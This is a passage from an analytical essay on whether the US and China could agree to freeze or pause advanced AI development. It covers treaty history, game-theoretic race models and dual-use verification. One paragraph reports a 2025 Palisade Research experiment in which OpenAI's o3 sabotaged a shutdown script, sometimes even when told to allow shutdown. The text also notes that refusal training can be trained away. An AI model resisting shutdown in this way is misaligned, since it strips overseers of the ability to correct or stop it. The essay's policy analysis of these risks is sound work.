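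The second and third arrangements are easy to confuse because both are called a freeze. Finke assumes a ceiling on computing power and expects AI to keep improving under it, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. A ceiling could therefore hurt the leader, while a true halt would weaken the laggard's hopes of catching up.

States sometimes accept a freeze that favours a rival. In 1993 China and India agreed to respect the existing line along their disputed border. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* treats this as a relative loss for India, because China kept the territory it held after winning the 1962 war. But India signed after five years of improving relations, so the case does not show that a state that is behind would accept a freeze while relations are still hostile.

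The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer comparison, because it limited the main weapon of the day between wary rivals. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan accepted this lower limit in return for a British and American promise not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to attack Japan. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio anyway, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

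Perkovich expects that whenever the balance behind an agreement shifts, the party that loses by the shift will become interested in cheating or leaving. He thinks Russia may have come to see itself as the loser under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. AI changes so fast that an agreement that looked fair at signing might look unfair a year later.

### Two suspicions about the same freeze

American hawks argue that China would use an agreement to overtake the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants limits on AI because it is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware that runs them, and because it intends to cheat. They think China would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They expect American law to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Communist Party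 to make sure that Chinese companies do not.

They compare this with the Treaty of Versailles. Other governments knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the will to respond. They also point to the Soviet record of violations. The honest side would also lose knowledge under a treaty, since its engineers would stop studying the restricted systems while the cheating side's engineers carried on.

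Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge the danger of losing control of AI. They cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which, in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that would have shut it down. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg take such results as a reason to control the spread of the most advanced AI, but they would do this by denying China chips, software, cloud access and talent while the United States builds as fast as it can. Their plan would do nothing to prevent an accident in an American laboratory.

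Their first reason also depends on their second. If both sides kept to a true halt, China would stay behind. It could catch up only by cheating, or if the agreement instead set a ceiling that China could reach. Most of the hawkish case therefore depends on expecting China to cheat. Perkovich gives this expectation some support, since he thinks cheating may be less risky for states without competing parties, independent organisations or a free press. But unlike Germany when it rearmed in secret, a country that cheated on this limit would expose itself to the danger that misaligned AI poses to both sides. That might deter Beijing if it took the danger seriously.

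Denial is hard to enforce and may work only for a time. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. They estimate that the West's advantage in these supplies will last five to ten years, with the longer figure requiring much stricter controls. After that, Washington would have less to offer China in exchange for restraint.

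Chinese officials may suspect that safety rules are a pretext for holding China back. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, as well as technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. Beijing had a similar suspicion in 1963, when it denounced the test ban treaty as a fraud meant to protect the existing powers' nuclear monopoly. It was partly right about Kennedy's motives. China tested its first nuclear bomb the following year.

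Aschenbrenner's plan to bargain only from a winning position and Bessent's remarks in Shenzhen give Beijing more grounds for suspicion. Neither makes the danger from misaligned AI less real, but a Chinese official who hears about it mostly from people who also want to keep China behind has an obvious reason to discount it.

The United States suspects that China would break a freeze, while China suspects that it would lose by keeping one. Better inspection would ease the American fear but worsen the Chinese one, because China could no longer catch up secretly, so China would need something in return for staying second.

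### What each side would ask for

China would probably ask for more chips and a share of the benefits of advanced AI. The United States would ask for inspections, an end to the copying of its models, and a quick way out if China or anyone else began to overtake it.

Under Grieco's formula, some of these concessions would hurt the leader far more than others. If the leader hands over something worth c and loses the use of it, as with scarce chips, its own gain falls by c and the rival's rises by c. The gap widens by 2c, so U falls by c(1 + 2k). When k is 1, U falls by 3 for each unit handed over. But if the leader can share something without losing it, such as the design of a new medicine, U falls by only kc, which is a third as much when k is 1. Washington should therefore find it easier to share medicines than chips. China might prefer chips, because it would own them, while the United States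 could stop sharing new discoveries after any quarrel.

Sharing technology can also help a rival's armed forces. Dodge and Hochberg recall Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953, which led the United States and others to spread nuclear materials and training for peaceful use. Some of this help ended up in weapons programmes. This is a good reason for the leader to be careful about what it shares, but it does not count against agreements that only limit what states build.

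The two sides would also argue about how the freeze should end. The leader would want to resume as soon as it was safe, with its lead intact. The laggard would fear that the leader, which has more chips, would pull further ahead as soon as the freeze ended. They would find little help in past treaties. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most instead cover what happens if one state wants to leave early.

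Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. The parties would then raise the limit on computing power in steps. Small steps should reassure the state that is behind, since each gives the leader less room to pull ahead. A council of experts could judge whether each step is safe, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent the council's power over them. Presumably each government would also care a great deal about who sat on it.

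He would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose this period because members would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building a large data centre, and the fastest such project so far took about four months. But China would get no more than four months' warning of an American withdrawal, and it would start seven months behind.

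A long freeze would be harder to negotiate than a short one. James Fearon (1998) explains why in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, using a model in which states first bargain over terms and then decide repeatedly whether to keep them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more to lose by cheating, so the agreement is easier to enforce. But they will also have to live with bad terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones. A freeze that lasted until somebody solved the alignment problem could go on for decades, and both governments might spend years bargaining over it while their laboratories kept working. A freeze renewed one year at a time, like the halt to nuclear tests that Eisenhower offered in 1958, would make the opening terms less important, but it would guarantee safety researchers only a year.

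### "Better dead than Red"

A government may believe that an AI race could destroy it and still choose to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", which expressed the view that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war. They draw on this comparison to warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

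Grieco's formula can produce the same preference. Suppose the winner of the race gets 10 and the loser gets −10, while a runaway AI gives both −100. A runaway AI leaves no gap between the rivals, so U is −100 for any k. Losing the race gives U = −10 − 20k, which is worse than −100 when k is above 4.5.

The table shows how much risk of ruin a state would accept at different values of k, assuming that a state that races either wins or ruins everyone, and that mutual restraint leaves the two sides level (U = 0).

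| k | Highest risk of ruin the state would run to avoid defeat | Highest risk it would run instead of mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 9% |
| 1 | 46% | 23% |
| 4.5 | 100% | 50% |

With these numbers, even a state that cared nothing about its rival's gains would run an 18% risk to avoid defeat. So officials who are not fanatics would tolerate a double-digit risk if they thought the alternative was losing.

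An agreement gives the state an alternative to defeat, which halves the risk it would accept in each row. The slogan omits this option because it compares ruin only with defeat. But a government that expects its rival to cheat will think that restraint leads to defeat, and will return to accepting the higher levels of risk. A laggard might also tolerate more risk than the last column suggests, because a freeze would leave it behind rather than level with its rival.

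The Cuban Missile Crisis gives some idea of how leaders weigh the risk of disaster against a loss to a rival. Finke cites an estimate attributed to Kennedy that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Kennedy ran that risk to get missiles out of Cuba, though leaving them there would have been a much smaller loss than permanent domination by a rival. Khrushchev, however, accepted a humiliating retreat when war looked close. He could see the danger growing daily and still had time to withdraw his missiles. The leaders of an AI race might not know that a system was about to escape their control until it was too late to back down.

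## How great a shared danger must be to outweigh hostility

Researchers have modelled mathematically how much worse losing control of AI must be than losing the race for two hostile states to do better by holding back. The models use invented numbers, so they are poor forecasts, but they show which assumptions decide the outcome.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of an AI race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Choosing less safety improves a team's chance of winning, but the winner's safety level determines how likely the world is to avoid disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds another team's victory. With no enmity, a team does not care who wins. At full enmity, it regards a rival's safe victory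 as no better than disaster, so it has more reason to choose less safety. Teams that know too much about each other's progress may also take greater risks. This is a problem for arms control, because inspectors checking a limit on AI might reveal that the race is close.

Some early models left out shared danger. In the basic version of *To regulate or not* (2019), an accident harms only the developer that skips precautions, so a careful rival might gain from it.

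### When a state would pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this kind of model to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each decide once whether to pause or race. The result depends on five quantities:

- W, the winner's advantage, is how much better it is to build superintelligence first than to see the rival do so, assuming it stays under control. It runs from 0 to 1 and reflects hostility, military uses and any benefits that reach the loser.
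- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- s is the level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.
- Δ is the leader's lead in capability.
- σ is uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W. Loss of control costs both states C, whichever of them caused it. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much speed a state gains by racing while its rival pauses. A state does best to match a rival's pause if

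C ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

It does best to pause even if the rival races if

C ≥ sW(eᴮ − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

When σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The table gives the two thresholds for several cases.

| State | Matches a pause if C is at least | Pauses even if the rival races if C is at least |
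|---|---|---|
| Either state, equally capable, W = 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Either state, equally capable, W = 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Leader, Δ = 0.1, W = 1 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Laggard, Δ = 0.1, W = 1 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| Leader, Δ = 0.2, W = 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, Δ = 0.2, W = 1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When W is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so a C of 1.6 means the drop from defeat to ruin is 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. That isn't a demanding condition for anyone who thinks loss of control could mean extinction.

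The threshold for pausing alone is much higher because doing so reduces the risk so little. If two equally capable states both race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one of them pauses, the other still wins 82% of the time, so the risk falls only to about 12%. The pausing state also gives up most of its chance of victory.

### Four situations

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four situations according to which outcomes are stable. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. The examples again assume that W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

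| Situation | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | Equal states, C between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Equal states, C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Δ = 0.2, C between 1.4 and 3.6 |

A lead can make an agreement harder or easier. Suppose C is 2. Equal states could agree to pause. But if one has a lead of 0.1, which gives it a 73% chance of winning when both act alike, the laggard will race whatever the leader does, so the leader will race too. Now suppose C is 5. Equal states would still each need assurance that the other would pause, but a leader 0.1 ahead would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would then do best to pause too. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable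 lead allows a country to be careful. But the laggard will pause only if it fears the shared danger enough, and that fear must be greater if its chance of winning when both act alike is lower.

Greater uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners has less effect on who wins. The parameter σ is better understood as uncertainty about which state will win. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins.

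### Trading hostility against fear

Both thresholds depend on the ratio (C + 1)/W, where C + 1 is how much worse losing control is than winning safely, and W is how much worse losing the race safely is than winning it. When σ is 0.1, equal states will match a pause once the ratio reaches about 2.6 and will pause alone once it reaches about 9.9.

Less hostility and more fear are therefore substitutes in this model. A state with W = 1 and C = 5 is in the same strategic position as one with W = 0.5 and C = 2, since the ratio is 6 for both. This is the best formal support for the argument from shared danger, because it shows that a large enough danger can have the same effect as better relations. The ratio is the inverse of enmity in the 2016 model, so Roussel and colleagues have made the trade-off clearer without changing the preferences behind it. Hostility can still outweigh the danger. With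 the earlier payoffs of 10 for victory, −10 for defeat and −100 for ruin, a state that ignores its rival's payoff has a ratio of 5.5, but one that weighs the gap between their payoffs as heavily as its own payoff has a ratio of only 2.2 and will race.

W also depends on more than hostility, so better relations would lower only part of it. If superintelligence could disarm any other country, a government might still fear coming second to a friendly one, because that country's next leader could be less friendly. W could also fall without better relations if the winner had to share what it gained.

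Between the two thresholds, fear alone is not enough to make both states pause, because each will race if it expects the other to. The model's payoffs imply how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before pausing becomes its own best choice. These figures are for equal states with σ at 0.1.

| (C + 1)/W | C if W = 1 | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 79% |
| 4 | 3 | 48% |
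| 6 | 5 | 20% |
| 9 | 8 | 3% |

So verification matters most when governments are only moderately afraid, because terrified governments can accept weak evidence about each other. Hostility probably makes agreement harder in two ways, by raising W and by making each government less willing to believe that the other has stopped. Roussel and colleagues model only the increase in W. More fear can offset both effects, but inspections can help only with the disbelief.

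### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does best to race whatever the other does. Their opponents describe a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. The difference matters for diplomacy because proof that a rival has stopped racing is enough to make a state stop in a trust dilemma, but makes it no more willing to stop in a prisoner's dilemma.

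A model published by RAND, an American research institute, allows for either possibility. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each of two countries develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of succeeding first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for catastrophic risks including misalignment. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

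(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the two countries face a trust dilemma. If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the left-hand side is 3. When c is 2, each country accelerates whatever it expects its rival to do. When c is 4, mutual caution is worth 5 to each country and accelerating alone is worth 4, so neither wants to break an agreement. But a country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates gets −2, when it would get 1 by accelerating too.

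In this model, no amount of fear makes a country hold back alone, because both countries bear the whole of c as soon as either accelerates. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that the danger depends on who wins, so a state can reduce it slightly by pausing alone. Their assumption fits better if the first superintelligence could prevent all others, while the RAND assumption fits better if any careless project could cause a disaster.

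Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence must be a trust dilemma if the usual case for racing is right. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The same assumption also makes the race more dangerous, because a system able to defeat any army would be just as formidable if it escaped, and it would probably have improved so fast that engineers had little time to test their controls.

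In the RAND formula, suppose that accelerating adds a risk r of ruin, and that ruin is m times as bad as the difference between winning and losing. Then c = r × m × (A − B), and the countries face a trust dilemma if r × m > 0.5 − x. The size of the prize, A − B, cancels out of this condition. If x is 0.2 and r is 15%, ruin only has to be more than twice as bad as the difference between winning and losing. However, if the prize keeps growing while ruin can't get worse than extinction, m will shrink, and the prisoner's dilemma may return.

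Katzke and Futerman also warn that a rival might attack to stop a racing state's project, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence might overthrow democracy at home. These dangers strengthen the case for restraint, but they have nothing to do with misalignment. The danger of attack exists only because the states are enemies, so in this respect hostility gives them a reason to agree. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a state which races makes its opponent more likely to race. The usual prisoner's dilemma leaves this out because it treats the two choices as independent.

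The amount of trust needed in a trust dilemma depends heavily on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a state gets 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone, although their table reverses those two figures. With the payoffs in the text, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. This fits their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

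In another of their examples, the United States is close to building a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as extinction even if China can control it. The United States therefore builds, and would stop only if it were at least 90% sure that China would stop too. Few inspection schemes between enemies could offer that much assurance.

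*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, responds to the writer Hunter Ash's argument that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". In the post's model, nothing happens if neither side builds, and a side that builds alone always wins. If ruin is n times as bad as victory is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the risk exceeds 1/(1 + n). Ash's 50% is right only if ruin is exactly as bad as victory is good. The threshold falls to 10% if ruin is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

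That formula does not include how bad defeat would be, so hatred of the rival never turns the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse defeat would be, the more confident a state must be in its rival. With a 15% risk and n = 9, the post's payoffs imply that a state must be 63% confident if defeat is as bad as victory is good, and 77% confident if defeat is three times as bad.

Fear of defeat has different effects in these models because the agreements they describe would do different things. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one state still wins eventually even if both pause. Their moratorium therefore resembles a slow, perfectly safe race, and a state that fears defeat is tempted to cheat. An agreement that ended the race would protect a state from defeat as well as from ruin. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models this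 kind of agreement and treats conquest by a rival as no better than destruction by AI. The paper acknowledges that states would probably prefer conquest, and that allowing for this could make breaking the agreement more tempting when the risk is low, since a state that raced and lost would suffer less. A lagging state that fears defeat thus has more reason to sign an agreement that ends the race than one that only makes it safer.

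### How much depends on the 15%

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with over 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But respondents were judging the overall danger from advanced AI, while the risk in the model is the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. The model also assumes that pausing removes all the danger. If a winner that had paused still ran a 5% risk, and racing gave the same boost in speed as before, the thresholds for equal states would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.7 and 13.8.

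Another problem is that the formula for B ties the speed a state gains to the risk it runs, so a state that runs little risk by racing also gains little speed. But in practice, a state that halts completely could fall far behind a rival that takes fairly good precautions. The next table compares the published model with a version in which racing always gives the same boost as it does at 15%. Each cell shows the threshold for matching a pause, then the threshold for pausing alone, for equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

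| Risk from racing | Speed gain depends on risk | Speed gain fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

The fixed version seems more realistic for a full halt, but it is much less favourable to a moratorium if the risk is low. A government that puts the risk at 5% would match a rival's pause only if it thought the drop from defeat to ruin was almost seven times the drop from victory to defeat. Some governments might well think so, but one that regards defeat as the end of the nation would not.

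### Races that last for years

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real race would not consist of one simultaneous choice. Governments could watch each other, change course and punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does.

If AGI looks distant, these earnings matter more than the final prize. Suppose that the prize term (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c by 2, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Two countries with fixed policies can still sustain caution if a cautious country earns at least 0.22 more per round than it would by accelerating. But accelerating may well be more profitable. If accelerating earns 1 more per round, c must exceed the prize term by 9 to keep both countries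 cautious. The commercial value of AI could therefore defeat an agreement even between governments that fear catastrophe more than they want to win.

If the countries can also retaliate, each may stay cautious to avoid provoking a permanent race. This works when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries do better under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. It also requires each country to notice when the other has accelerated.

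Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, look more closely at the problem of noticing. They model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China.

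Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The hazard is roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if both firms raced. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain an agreement to go no faster than safety research. If it is above (1 − g)α, always racing is not stable. Between these two values, both restraint and racing are stable, as in a trust dilemma.

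With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, which makes restraint easier to sustain. More surprisingly, a fiercer rivalry has a similar effect. If β rises to 1.5 while g stays at 0.5, the lower boundary falls to 0.25. Each firm can see the other speed up and respond at once, so their gains from racing mostly cancel out.

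Secrecy removes some of this protection. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a lead that its rival cannot later erase. When the hazard is in the middle range, firms then keep holding back only if rivals would discover hidden progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to speed up discovery. In their model, however, no firm ever wins outright. A state that expected superintelligence to end the contest would worry less about retaliation.

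Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether states deploy AGI. Suppose deploying AGI lowers a state's payoff by 1. The AGI has a 50% chance of staying aligned, in which case it is worth V to the state that deployed it and nothing to its rival. Otherwise, each state loses 10. A state then expects 0.5V − 5 − 1 if it deploys and −5 if it lets its rival deploy. The expected loss from ruin is 5 either way, so the state deploys once V exceeds 2, even though its expected payoff is negative until V reaches 12. If ruin meant a loss of 20 instead, V would have to exceed 22 for the state to expect a gain, but the state would still deploy once V exceeded 2.

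The result follows from the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Tan says so when he contrasts his model with RAND's, which describes countries that have not yet begun to race. His states are in effect stuck at the bad outcome of a trust dilemma. He predicts that smaller AI disasters would not stop them, but a disaster might if it persuaded each government that the other was about to stop. Sharing the prize would also help. In the example with ruin at 10, states would no longer deploy at an expected loss if the loser were guaranteed about 45% of the gains.

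Other recent models also give mixed results. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks, including misalignment, to a series of games between the United States and China could create conditions for cooperation.

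### When one state thinks the danger is small

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C, and Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the risks and benefits alike. Real governments may disagree. Suppose Beijing and Washington are equally capable, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, but Beijing puts C at 5 and Washington puts it at 1. Washington's estimate is below the 1.6 needed to match a pause, so it races. Beijing would have paused if Washington had, but its estimate is below the 8.9 needed to pause alone, so Washington's lower estimate leads both to race.

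Verification cannot solve this problem, because Washington would race even with perfect proof that Beijing had stopped. Washington would match a pause only if it became more afraid or W fell. With C at 1, W would have to be about 0.77 or less, and if Washington put C at 0.3, W would have to fall to about 0.5. Rapprochement therefore matters most when one of the governments is not very worried about AI.

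Two worried governments can also fail if each thinks the other is not worried. If both put C at 5 but each is less than 20% confident that the other will pause, they will race. Both would have reason to tell each other how afraid they were, but a state that intends to race also benefits when its rival pauses, so it too has reason to emphasize the danger. Speeches about the risks of AI are therefore weak evidence of what a government will do. A sacrifice the rival can see, such as delaying the government's own most advanced project, would be better evidence.

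States may agree about how terrible a catastrophe would be and still disagree about how hard it is to prevent. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) lets players hold different beliefs about how much safety a given investment produces. A player who thinks a small investment is enough sees less need to spend on safety. Similarly, a government convinced that its engineers have nearly solved alignment will see little risk in racing, even if it thinks losing control would mean extinction.

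Greater fear can even make a race worse if each government trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Tan calls the extra incentive to deploy first a "saviour premium". It equals the loss from ruin multiplied by the difference between the chances of success a state gives its own system and its rival's. If a state gives its own system a 90% chance of staying aligned and its rival's 60%, and ruin would mean a loss of 10, the premium is 3. If deploying meant a loss of 1, the state would still rather deploy than let the rival do so, even if the system were worth nothing to it. If the loss from ruin were 20, the premium would double. Both governments can reason this way at once, so more alarm would make each keener to deploy first. Evidence that the rival's precautions work would reduce the premium, so even hostile governments have some reason to show each other how they test their systems.

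## When the dangerous AI is also the militarily useful AI

A laboratory that shows a rival how it tests its AI may also reveal what that AI can do. This is a problem for premise 5, that each side can be sure of the other's compliance without trusting it beforehand. Premise 4, that the remedy requires neither side to give up an advantage it values more than removing the danger, has a related weakness. The systems that might one day escape control are also the ones that companies and armed forces most want, so a state that gives them up to remove the danger also loses the advantage.

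### One system, many uses

A general AI model, unlike a missile, can serve many purposes, and its users choose which. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust by training it on text, computer code and images of almost every kind. This training gives it skills that apply in many fields. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software so that engineers can repair it could find the same flaw for a military unit that wants to break in. One that predicts which molecules will make good medicines can help predict which will make good poisons. Planning deliveries for a supermarket is much like planning them for an army.

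Like the models, the chips have both civilian and military uses. They multiply large tables of numbers, and the arithmetic is the same whether the tables describe tumours or submarines. Training methods carry over too, so a developer who can reward a system for winning a strategy game can also reward it for winning a simulated air battle.

Work that makes AI obey also has both civilian and military uses. An officer can't rely on a system that ignores orders, or that behaves differently in battle than it did in tests. Misalignment therefore limits what armed forces can do with AI, and solving it would remove that limit along with the shared danger. Some safety work instead makes AI less useful to an army, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, although anyone who holds the weights can usually train the refusals away.

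### Two scales for dual use

Nearly all technology is dual use to some degree, so dual use alone can't explain why states limit some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) instead rates technologies on two scales. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. This depends on what the technology looks like, how differently makers develop the military version, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. The second is integration, or how widely the technology is used across the economy and the armed forces.

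If military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch a cheat. A close look reveals a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty when the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies on these two scales, and some moved between categories as they developed.

| | Few uses | Many uses across the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
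| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties faced few technical obstacles | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: treaties relied on spying or on restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear technology: treaties needed intrusive inspections, and states accepted them | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since about 1970: almost no treaties |

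Vaynman and Volpe call the last category a "dead zone". The only treaty in it is the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which did not stop the Soviet Union from working on smallpox.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons while they were also negotiating about missiles, so the two efforts can be compared. They signed SALT II in June 1979, but their satellite talks had stalled well before the invasion of Afghanistan. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans, who regarded it as civilian, struggled to find a way to prove it harmless. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could reveal too much about American satellites. Talks failed again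 between 1987 and 1989, even though relations had improved and the superpowers were agreeing to intrusive inspections of their missiles.

Rumer credits détente for the missile caps of 1972, but easier monitoring also helped. Vaynman and Volpe point out that an American proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites and Washington wanted inspectors at both. By 1971 the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known pads, so American intelligence could easily tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit better spy satellites. These changes came within a few years of each other, and nobody can say which mattered most.

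### Where AI belongs on the scales

Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among their 24 technologies, but their conclusion places it in the dead zone, and they expect attempts to control it to face insurmountable problems. AI does badly on every part of the first scale. A hospital's model and an army's look alike on a disk, and their developers may have trained them the same way until the last stage. Both can run in ordinary data centres. Converting one into the other may take only new instructions or some further training. On the second scale, copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so firms and armed forces can use it in nearly everything they do.

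The prediction has held so far, since no rival governments have agreed on a limit on military AI that either can check. But governments have hardly tried, and the prediction is based on a small sample of five other technologies.

AI also looks more manageable if the treaty covers only the training of the most advanced models, which takes thousands of expensive chips and is possible for only a few companies. Military nuclear technology is similarly concentrated in a small number of special plants, though it is hard to tell apart from civilian nuclear technology. When West Germany negotiated over nuclear inspections in 1967, its officials worried about industrial espionage but not about exposing the rest of their armed forces, because inspecting a reactor reveals little about conventional weapons. Inspecting a data centre could expose more, because the building that trains a new model may also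 hold the records of banks, hospitals and government departments, and the training methods are among the owner's most valuable secrets.

A cap on training offers another way around the first scale, because it would forbid both military and civilian uses, whereas Vaynman and Volpe have in mind treaties that ban only the military use. An inspector would need to know how much computing went into a model, but not whether a hospital or an army had ordered it. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have done something similar between the world wars by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to tell an army's lorries from a grocer's. They didn't, presumably because motor vehicles were too useful to give up. A ban of this kind makes premise 5 easier to satisfy but premise 4 harder, since both countries would lose the civilian benefits along with the weapons.

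Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use such technologies while leaving states free to possess them. The Lima statement on nuclear decisions and the Shenzhen understanding on military AI are both of this type. The drawback is that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. They may be able to tolerate that after a cyberattack, but a rule about use is little help against a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

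### When inspectors can help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely limit their arms, though doing so could save a great deal of money, partly because inspectors would see too much. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, since a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. But someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns its layout, its defences and what else it contains. An agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by exploiting the weaknesses it has seen. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

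Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how hostility between states makes inspection harder. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet he went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. They also needed to question the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes, but it also protected him. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

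Inspectors from a friendly country would have learned the same things, but the information was dangerous to Saddam because Washington wanted to use it. So although inspections reduce the inspecting state's need to trust its rival's promises about weapons, the inspected state has to trust the inspecting state not to misuse what it learns. The more hostile the inspecting state, the less reason there is to trust it.

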